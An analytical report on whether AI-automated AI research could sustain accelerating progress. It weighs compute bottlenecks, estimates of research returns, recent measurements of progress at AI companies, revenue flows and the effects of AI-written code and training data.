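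This weakens one of Forethought's better arguments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. Algorithms kept improving anyway, and Forethought infers that these experiments can't have been the bottleneck. But if much of that improvement came from making models larger, the growth in training compute may have kept progress going while experiments became scarcer. A company with a fixed stock of chips would not have that growth.

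### When the supply of chips keeps growing

No leading company has a fixed stock of chips, though assuming one is useful for isolating the effect of software. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The world's total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

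Suppose again that AI multiplies research labour by 30, but that research compute also grows 3.3-fold. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, research goes 5.9 times as fast instead of 1.9 times. With σ at 2, it goes 13.3 times as fast instead of 10.5. Extra chips make the most difference when labour is a poor substitute for them. If σ is as low as the pessimists think, the pace of AI research over the next few years will depend largely on how fast companies can get more chips.

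The recent acceleration at Anthropic doesn't show whether a shortage of computing power would hold the speed-up back, because compute and AI labour increased together. The company's spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its models were becoming much more useful to its researchers. Outsiders can't tell how much the extra AI labour would have achieved without the extra compute.

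Cunningham and his colleague write in their METR note that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A company could get much better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and comparing their progress, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by asking research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice as many researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

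## When would the improvements start to sustain themselves?

A speedup in research doesn't necessarily lead to further speedups. If a company gives its researchers a new coding agent, their output may double. But unless their discoveries make the next agent better at research, the company gets this gain only once, and progress slows again as the easy discoveries run out.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition for a lasting acceleration as a "reproduction number", a term from epidemiology. AI progress amplifies itself when the feedback from each improvement outweighs the rising difficulty of further improvement, just as a disease spreads when each case causes more than one new case. In the paper's simplest model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress but doesn't affect whether progress amplifies itself. A company could therefore pass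 Anthropic's test of a doubled pace without having a self-sustaining loop.

### The condition for lasting acceleration

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the condition with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month on a fixed set of chips. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The number of papers needed triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles, so progress keeps slowing.

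If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first takes two months, the second 1.5 and the third about 1.1. Taken literally, this pattern implies infinitely many doublings within eight months. At the turning point, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, and therefore the same amount of time.

Economists use a more general formula:

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

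S is the level of AI software, R is the research input and k is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

When people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. When AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Replacing R with S (and adjusting the constant) gives:

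growth rate of S = k × S^(λ−β)

The growth rate now increases as software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of S multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β−λ). With λ at 1 and r at 1.25, β is 0.8, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, of the time of the last. With r at 0.8, β is 1.25, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the formula gives:

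| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 119 days | 100 days | 87 days |
| Fifth doubling | 200 days | 100 days | 57 days |
| Tenth doubling | 476 days | 100 days | 29 days |
| All ten together | 6.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.6 years |

A loop with r below 1 can still be fast at first. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes the software about 30 times as good in less than a year. They consider that roughly comparable to current yearly progress from software and hardware combined, except that the systems would start out as good as human researchers.

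Even when r is above 1, nobody expects infinite progress. The formula describes only the part of the path before software approaches some limit. It also treats better software as more AI workers rather than smarter ones. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) therefore calls it a model of a "labour explosion" and something of a lower bound, since developers could also use the research to make the systems more intelligent.

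### Partial automation weakens the loop

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do some of it, better software increases only part of the research input. If we give AI work a weight w in the total and assume that AI and human work can replace each other moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 1), R rises in proportion to S^w, and the condition becomes w × r > 1.

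If AI and human work are weighted equally, doubling the AI part raises the total research input by only 41%. An r of 1.25 then has the effect of 0.63, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. For that, AI's weight would have to be above 80% with the same r. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its research, but that figure doesn't measure this weight. People still took part in all of the company's research in August 2026, so the simple condition for full automation does not yet apply.

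The need for experiments weakens the loop in the same way if the supply of chips is fixed. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill examine this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. According to a machine-written summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they find that giving compute a weight of two thirds cuts effective returns roughly threefold, to below 1. An r of 1.4 would fall to about 0.5. The size of the loss depends on how easily labour can replace compute.

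### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r from past progress, because human researchers have also faced diminishing returns. If λ is 1, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. With an r of 1.4, doubling the total effort spent on a field would make its software about 2.6 times as efficient.

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field as a measure of effort:

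| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, which is closest to today's AI research. The estimate of r for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so r could be below or above 1. They also mention a preliminary Epoch AI analysis suggesting that r is at least as high for language models.

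These estimates probably overstate how much of the progress came from researchers. Chips became faster and more plentiful over the same years, so researchers could run more experiments. If that accounts for part of the progress, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the estimates suggest. The image recognition figures also measure the computing power needed to train a system, but how many AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power each one uses after training.

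Efficiency figures may also err in the other direction, because they leave out improvements that let AI do something new, such as follow instructions in a conversation. Eth and Davidson think these improvements have mattered more than doing old tasks with less computing power. Overall, the evidence makes a value above 1 quite plausible, but it doesn't establish one for automated research on a fixed stock of chips.

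### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Thomas Houlden ran a simulation for Forethought using a range of values for r. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. They put the chances of the same amounts of progress within four months at about 40% and 10%.

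The simulation begins once AI does all AI research and supplies 900 times as much research labour as people did. It estimates what would happen after that point, not how likely companies are to reach it. Its main assumptions are:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Computing power for research | Constant |
| Pauses for safety checks or legal review | None |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 |
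| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
| Possible further gains in software efficiency | A millionfold to 10 quadrillionfold |
| Share of recent AI progress that came from software | Half |

Davidson and Houlden adjusted the historical evidence on r downwards for a shortage of experiments and upwards because AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. Their range implies a probability of about 60% that r is above 1. Their probability of fitting three years of progress into one is also about 60%, but the two figures measure different things.

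The simulation keeps chips fixed, and software supplied only half of past progress, so fitting three years of AI progress into one would require six years' worth of software progress. A sixfold speed-up lasting a year would be enough, and the median initial speed-up is eightfold. Much of the 60% therefore comes from the one-off gain of adding so many AI researchers, provided progress doesn't slow down too quickly afterwards. Fitting ten years into one would require 20 years' worth of software progress, so in most cases the loop itself would have to accelerate.

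Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their estimate of the limit on further gains is largely guesswork, and they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". But they take seriously the broader result that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect a thirtyfold speed-up without a radically new kind of AI.

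### A round of the loop takes time

When r is above 1, the formula predicts that software will soon be doubling every few days, and then every few hours. In practice, each new model must finish training before it can help design the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and argues that most models of the process neglect it.

If each generation of AI took three months, and successive generations multiplied capability by 2, 4 and 8, AI would be 64 times as capable after nine months. That is faster than exponential growth, because each generation multiplies capability by more than the last. But capability would still be finite after any given number of months, because only a limited number of generations would have been completed. Forethought shows that capability can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the time per generation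 shrinks rapidly towards zero. It expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end once developers can't shorten the generations any further.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise finds that the length of the development cycle limits amplification when research moves very fast. More efficient algorithms could shorten the cycle, but developers would face the same trade-off as with experiments. If a new method needs a tenth of the computing power, a company can train the same model in 10 days instead of 100, or train a better one in 100 days.

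Better instructions for an agent, or a faster program for running it, can help with research the same day, without waiting for a new model. These improvements could speed up the self-improvement loop for a while, but each new model would still have to be trained and tested.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

The September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues is the most direct attempt to test the loop with current figures. They estimate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of AI ability, must increase research productivity by about 15% for progress to sustain itself without more staff or chips.

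The calculation multiplies the strengths of three steps in the loop:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

The return to research is estimated by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. Both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in research produced about a 1% improvement in algorithms, which gives a value of 1. The value for the last step, 6.5, comes from the relationship between computing power and index scores. It means that doubling either training compute or the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index score.

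The middle step must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Gaining one more point takes roughly 15% better algorithms, which take roughly 15% more research. If a model that scores one point higher increases research by more than that, its successor will improve by more than one point, and the gains will grow with each round. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the gains to grow, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

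Productivity seems to have increased by less than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, staff would have become about nine times as productive.

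Even the 9% is probably too high. It relies on people's estimates of their own output, and staff time is only one input into research. The numbers also don't match exactly, since the fourfold estimate was for Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points end at Opus 4.8. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase in the rate. If productivity had risen only 1.3-fold over the first eight points and the rest of the way to fourfold over the next eight, the recent rate would already be 15% per point. This split is hypothetical, but some increase is likely. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

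The threshold is uncertain too. Another estimate they cite has algorithms improving tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough to sustain the improvements. However, the faster rate fits the index poorly. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Combined with a tenfold yearly improvement in algorithms, that growth should have added about 25 points a year to the index. A threefold improvement would give about 17, much closer to what Epoch AI has recorded.

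The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger. That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Cunningham and Whitfill describe the calculation as "very loose" and a first draft in their note for METR.

### How far short could it be?

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. But judging by the 9% and 15% above, the shortfall seems to be less than a factor of 2.

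Most of this difference could come from how much one trusts Anthropic staff's estimate of a fourfold gain. If AI had made research only 1.5 times as productive over the same 16 points, each point would have added about 2.5%, and the loop would have to be six times stronger to sustain itself. Any true gain between about 1.3 and 1.6 times would put the shortfall within Naam's range. Measured gains in ordinary software development are mostly of that size, so his figure is plausible even under Cunningham and colleagues' formula.

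A loop that is several times too weak to sustain itself could become strong enough fairly soon if AI took over the remaining parts of research. It could also weaken again afterward, because AI may help much more with some kinds of improvement than others. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". For example, if a training program uses a chip at 50% of its top speed, even a perfect programmer can at most double the program's speed. After that, progress depends on other changes, such as a better model design, which take longer to test.

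*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches very quickly but still leave the high ones to people. Fast early progress would then be a poor guide to how long the progress will last.

A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows how much work further improvements can take once the easy ones have been found. With 82 improvements, the participants made the training 33 times as fast. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports METR's estimate that each further 1% took people about 16 hours, most of which went into ideas that didn't work. METR then had six AI models continue from a version that people had already improved many times. The models made only small contributions, with up to $10,000 to spend on each attempt.

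The effort needed for each further 1% increase in a program's speed is a useful measure of diminishing returns. If that effort doubles each time the program becomes twice as fast, r is 1. If it rises more slowly, r is above 1. Companies could track this for their own training programs.

### When software alone is not enough

Even if the software loop remains too weak to sustain the acceleration, a wider loop might. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes one loop in which AI also designs better chips, and a still wider one in which it speeds up their production too. The three loops would reinforce each other, but the wider two take longer because factories have to make the new chips before anyone can use them.

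Revenue creates another feedback loop, because a better model brings in more money for the chips and data that help produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain an acceleration when research feedback alone cannot. The loop already operates to some extent at AI companies, although much of their spending still depends on investors' expectations rather than revenue.

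The wider loops are also easier to interrupt. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Software research inside a company has no comparable planning stage, which is one reason a software-only explosion would leave governments less time to respond.

Several companies together may also reach the threshold before any one of them does. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes how improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. Counting only the feedback within one company could therefore miss part of the loop.

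### What people inside the field expect

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast covers full automation, where Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts, but doesn't cover whether r will be above 1. Multiplying his 60% by their 60% gives a 36% chance that full automation arrives by the end of 2028 and leads to three years of progress in one. This figure is rough because Clark's system could be much slower or more expensive to run than the one they simulated.

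Other forecasters had been more cautious. In an August 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasts, gave it an 8% chance. Both groups answered before most of the growth in AI-written code in 2026, and the question required a larger acceleration than Clark's does.

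On 28 September 2026, Clark joined 21 other researchers in a paper warning of an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) summarises the argument in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but because companies can copy AI systems, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. These automated researchers would help build better successors, so the workforce could keep growing.

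Adding millions of researchers would produce a large one-off speed-up whatever the value of r. The paper goes further, citing preliminary evidence that the feedback could also overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the paper also accepts that hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

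They do expect automation itself to advance quickly. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, reports their view that within two years AI could mostly take over research projects that last months. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, and they have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. Their concern is therefore worth taking seriously, but it isn't a measurement of the self-improvement loop.

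The paper also asks governments to make companies report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues want similar figures from companies for their own calculation, and currently have no data on how much AI companies spend running AI for research.

### Has measured progress accelerated?

If feedback from AI-written code were already strong, AI models should have improved faster as the share of code written by AI rose. At Anthropic, that share rose from a few per cent in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a nearly steady rate. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives the model a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to Epoch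 AI's trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 15 points on this index correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute, so even a straight line means that effective compute grows tenfold every year. A self-sustaining acceleration would make the line curve upwards, and by September 2026 it had not clearly done so.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. At that time AI wrote almost none of Anthropic's code, and coding agents were not yet in wide use, so something else must have caused most of that change. Another speedup would therefore not prove that AI-written code had caused it.

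The steady line rules out a large and immediate effect on the best released models. If AI had doubled their pace of improvement from January 2026, the best score in September would have been about 10 points above the trend. A 20% speed-up would have added only about 2 points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between models, so the test can't rule out modest feedback.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace recently doubled doesn't contradict this. A company catching up can accelerate while the best score from any company stays on its old trend, and the doubling depended on models that Anthropic had not released.

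The delay between research and release is another reason for caution. A model released in September is built on research from months earlier, when agents were doing less. The programmer Simon Willison points to a chart showing that the daily cost of the median OpenAI researcher's coding agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the jump after late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the research that Astra helped with could only affect later models.

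Rising difficulty could also hide AI's contribution. Companies have needed ever more researchers and chips to keep the index rising at the same rate. If improvements had become harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI's help, so a steady trend is consistent with AI having made research considerably more productive. But AI would then only be offsetting the added difficulty, not producing a self-sustaining acceleration. The trend is therefore better evidence against a loop that was already accelerating by mid-2026 than against AI having made research more productive.

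A second measure of progress is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024.

Doubling times have shortened, as one would expect from a loop with r above 1, but this change also goes back to 2024, and they have not clearly continued to shrink. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, though for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Horizon length also doesn't directly measure how good AI software is, because a small improvement in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

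The measurements also became less reliable just as agents were taking over more research. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This is about a third of a doubling, so it barely affects the long-term trend, but it makes short-term changes harder to interpret. By May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because it had too few long tasks to measure longer horizons reliably.

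## Does code written outside the laboratories bring self-improvement closer?

Most AI-written code is in websites, apps and business software that play no part in training a model, but it could speed up AI development indirectly. Programmers outside the laboratories improve free tools that AI developers rely on. Customers pay AI companies for coding help, and the companies use the money to buy chips. The customers' coding sessions also produce training data, and cheaper code lets more people run AI experiments.

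### Shared tools

vLLM and SGLang are free, open-source programs for running large language models. Each loads a model onto the chips and schedules many users' requests so that the chips stay busy. If such a program, or "engine", produces 10% more text per second, everyone who uses it needs about 9% less chip time for the same work. Developers also use these engines in training, because a model that learns by trial and error has to generate a great many attempts.

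Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026) found in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* that vLLM merged an average of 38 pull requests a month between February and September 2023, and 797 a month between January 2025 and June 2026. SGLang, which started later, went from 42 a month to 743. According to @IT, GitHub's latest yearly report ranks both among the independent projects that gained contributors fastest.

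Li and colleagues call the growth "overwhelmingly human-driven" because bot accounts opened fewer than 0.2% of the merged pull requests. That figure doesn't support the conclusion, since pull requests made with Claude Code usually appear under the user's name. They also suggest that AI may have written a substantial fraction of the pull requests and accept that account data can't settle the question.

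Most of the growth probably came from more people joining. vLLM averaged 274 authors a month in the later period. It can't have had more than about 38 in the earlier one, because each author needed at least one merged pull request to count. The number of authors therefore grew at least sevenfold, while pull requests per author at most tripled. AI may have helped some of these people contribute, but a popular new project would have attracted many of them anyway.

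Direct measurements of agents' changes are better evidence. *VibeServe* (2026), from the University of Washington's SyFI research group, describes two sets of agents that tried to run the same open model as fast as possible on an AMD chip. One set improved the SGLang engine by merging pairs of kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip), and each merger increased the text generated per second by 6% to 7%. Ten gains of this size, if that many remain to be found, would make an engine about 1.9 times as fast.

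The other agents wrote an engine from scratch for that one model and chip. After about 25 hours, it produced 1,375 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 815 for the improved SGLang. The agents working on SGLang were at a disadvantage because its memory and scheduling systems have to suit every user, so a large change in one place affects many others.

Custom inference engines written by agents could weaken the case that AI-written code speeds up AI through shared tools. If these engines become easy to write, companies may build private ones, and the improvements will no longer reach everyone. So far, the advantage depends on the setup. SyFI (2026) reports that its custom engines only matched vLLM and SGLang on a popular, heavily optimised setup, but were 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on others.

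Companies report larger gains for single kernels. The data company Databricks claims in *Achieving extreme efficiency through specialized GPU kernel generation* that AI-generated kernels for one model ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones in vLLM. Amdahl's law applies here too. If a kernel takes up 10% of an engine's running time, making it 5.2 times as fast makes the engine only 9% faster. Some AI-written kernels have reached the shared tools. SGLang and another engine, LMDeploy, accepted changes produced by the system described in *Kernel-Smith*, but acceptance doesn't show how much the changes saved.

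Kernels also suit AI unusually well, because their speed is easy to measure. In ordinary software, *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (2025) found that AI-proposed speed improvements fell short of human ones in three of four projects, and that some made the program slower. The models it tested are now old. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) found that projects rejected agents' speed improvements more often than their other changes, although low-level improvements did better.

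AI-written code can make shared engines cheaper to run, usually by a few per cent per change. University groups and smaller companies probably benefit most. A frontier company that runs a private engine benefits only if it adopts the ideas behind those changes.

### Customers who pay for chips

Coding tools have brought in a great deal of money, and Anthropic's stock market filing makes part of this route unusually easy to follow.

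| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whole of 2024 | $386 million | Company filing |
| Whole of 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company filing |
| Yearly rate at the end of October 2026 | $81 billion | Internal figure, not independently verified |
| Claude Code only, yearly rate in November 2025 | $1 billion | Unconfirmed |
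| Claude Code only, yearly rate in February 2026 | $2.5 billion | Unconfirmed |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and the 2026 figures for the whole company come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A yearly rate, or "run rate", projects recent sales over a full year, so the $81 billion is not money that Anthropic has received. The Claude Code figures come from *Meet the father of Claude*, a page by the investment firm InterCapital.

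It is unclear how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that much of the growth came from businesses using Claude to write software and do office work, but the totals don't separate the two. Claude Code's $1 billion run rate in November 2025 was about a ninth of the $9 billion that Anthropic gave for the whole company at the end of that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. Coding's true share must be higher, because companies that make other coding tools also pay to use Claude.

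We can estimate how much of this money is available for research from figures in Tom's Hardware. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had 2% of its revenue, about $23 million, left after paying for serving customers, partner fees and marketing. Computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion, so investors paid for nearly all of it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had 66% left, about $10.8 billion, and the same kinds of computing cost at least $5.9 billion. Customers' payments now covered this computing and most of the company's other costs, leaving an operating loss of $693 million.

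This route doesn't require customers to write good software. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, so an app that nobody downloads brings in as much as a popular one that took the same number of tokens to write. But customers will keep paying only if they think the results are worth the price.

The money also takes time to have an effect, because Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so the supply of chips probably limited its research that summer more than money did. But investors would hardly have provided so much without the growth in revenue, and they have since provided more. Anthropic's stock market listing in November and a private sale of shares together raised $107.3 billion, according to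 Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, and the company plans to spend some of it on computing.

Growth may not continue at this pace. Anthropic's revenue rose about 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but only about 1.5-fold between the second and third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and about $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026. It would owe much of that even if customers left. Research might briefly gain the chips those customers had used, but the company would struggle to pay for them.

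### When customers and researchers want the same chips

A chip that is processing a customer's coding request can't run an experiment at the same time. Anthropic says its agent products use more computing power than its other products, so running agents for customers leaves less for experiments.

Whether serving customers helps or hurts research depends on whether the company can buy more chips. In the first half of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving paying customers brought in about $6.80 in revenue, which left about $4.50 after the serving cost, partner fees and marketing. Using a chip to serve customers for a day can therefore fund several days of chip time for research if more chips are for sale, but if none are, research loses a day of chip time.

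Anthropic has been somewhere in between. It has been short of computing power throughout, but its supply has grown quickly. Serving customers accounted for at most 44% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Coding customers therefore don't seem to have crowded out research, although the researchers could surely have used the computing power that went to serving.

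### Training on people's coding sessions

A public repository mostly shows finished code. Suppose a developer asks an AI tool to fix an error in how her program handles dates. The tool suggests ten lines, and she keeps eight, corrects one and deletes another. The repository contains only the final nine lines, but the tool's records also contain her request, the mistake and the correction. An agent's records may also include the test that failed and the change that made it pass. These records are valuable for training because they show where the model goes wrong.

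In March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train AI models on data from Free, Pro and Pro+ users of its Copilot tool, unless they opt out. The data can include the code that users accept or change, the surrounding code, file names, the project's layout, and users' ratings of suggestions. GitHub excludes users on its Business and Enterprise plans, so the data leaves out a lot of professional work.

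GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) rules out training on the stored contents of private repositories. However, when someone uses Copilot in a private repository, GitHub can train on the snippets that Copilot processes. GitHub may share this data with Microsoft, its owner, but not with outside model companies for their own training. Anthropic, whose models Copilot offers, therefore can't train on it. Anthropic does train on its own users' chats and coding sessions unless they opt out, according to Feedbagel's *GitHub Updates Copilot Data Usage Policy*.

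GitHub's evidence that training on users' interactions improves Copilot comes from Microsoft employees. After GitHub added the employees' interactions to its training data, users accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. GitHub didn't publish the size of the increase. A higher acceptance rate shows that people liked the suggestions more, but not that the code was better.

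The data route probably improves coding tools, but it is less clear that it improves AI research, because most Copilot users are not doing AI research. A record of someone fixing a web form contains little about which experiment to run next. The research sessions that Anthropic used to compare Claude's judgement with its researchers' are much closer to what an automated researcher would need, and they came from inside the company.

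### More people running experiments

A biologist or a student who couldn't write training code two years ago can now ask an agent to write it. If many more people test ideas about AI, some will find things the laboratories have missed.

The evidence that code written outside the laboratories brings self-improvement closer is thin. Since 2025, about 40% of each month's contributors to vLLM and SGLang have been new to that project, which is about 110 people a month for vLLM and 75 for SGLang. But someone new to vLLM may have worked in AI for ten years, and fast-growing projects always have many newcomers. Each newcomer also adds to the maintainers' workload.

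Outsiders still need chips, although small experiments are cheap. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested on AI safety problems needed one chip for about half an hour per attempt, which an outsider can afford. Frontier companies could use the results if outsiders publish them, but outsiders can't check whether an improvement carries over to large models. More people could therefore produce more good ideas, but testing those ideas on large models would remain a bottleneck.

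### Could AI-written code make later models worse?

AI now writes more and more of the public code that developers use to train models. If each generation of models learns mainly from the previous generation's output, the result can be model collapse, a gradual loss of variety and accuracy.

Suppose one program in a hundred uses a valuable technique, and a developer trains a model on 100 randomly chosen programs. The chance that none of them contains the technique is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none does, the model doesn't learn the technique and won't use it in the programs it writes. Later models trained only on their predecessors' programs can't learn it either, and each generation can lose other techniques in the same way.

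A larger sample of programs is more likely to include common techniques, but it can still miss the rarest ones. A million programs will almost certainly include a technique that one program in a hundred uses, but they have a 37% chance of missing one that appears in one program in a million. Rare techniques therefore disappear first, and the code becomes more uniform. Mistakes can also build up. If a model often uses an outdated command, the next model's training data will contain that command more often than human code would.

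The example depends on the new programs replacing the human ones and on nobody selecting among them. If the developer keeps the original 100 programs and adds the model's output, any technique in the originals stays in the data, though it may become rarer. Keeping only programs that pass a good test removes many of the mistakes, because the test supplies information that the model didn't have.

AI companies can avoid both conditions. They can keep the code that people wrote before 2022, and they can test whether programs work by running them. They even train on AI output deliberately. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can produce many mathematics problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check. Companies also routinely train small, cheap models on the output of large ones.

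Public code is a less controlled source. Liu and colleagues found that some defects from AI-assisted commits stay in it for months. Developers can't reliably filter out AI-written code because much of it is unmarked, and older human code has no examples of how to use a library released last month. Outright collapse seems unlikely, but more uniform code and repeated mistakes could slow improvement somewhat. The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising through September 2026, so other gains have outweighed any such harm so far.

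### Could good training data run short?

Even if AI-written code does no harm, it may not contain what the next models need. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and Transformer cites guesses that generating data uses about 20% of their computing power.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues that a shortage of data will slow any intelligence explosion. AI research involves many skills that people learn through experience, such as coordinating dozens of projects or running an enormous cluster of chips. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Companies could try to record what their employees know, but Reed expects that even if everyone at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to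 train on them would fail.

Suppliers describe a similar problem today. Trajectory Labs builds practice environments where models learn to resist hidden malicious instructions. Its chief executive, Peter McIntyre, says that good tasks require expert attackers and that only a limited number are available to hire. He says a company that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Forethought's Tom Davidson replies that AI could learn from much less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed vastly more practice, which shows that learning can be much more efficient. Automated researchers might discover a more efficient way to learn using tasks that a computer can check, then apply it to other skills. Reed doubts this because he thinks inventing a new way of learning is the kind of work that automated researchers will be worst at.

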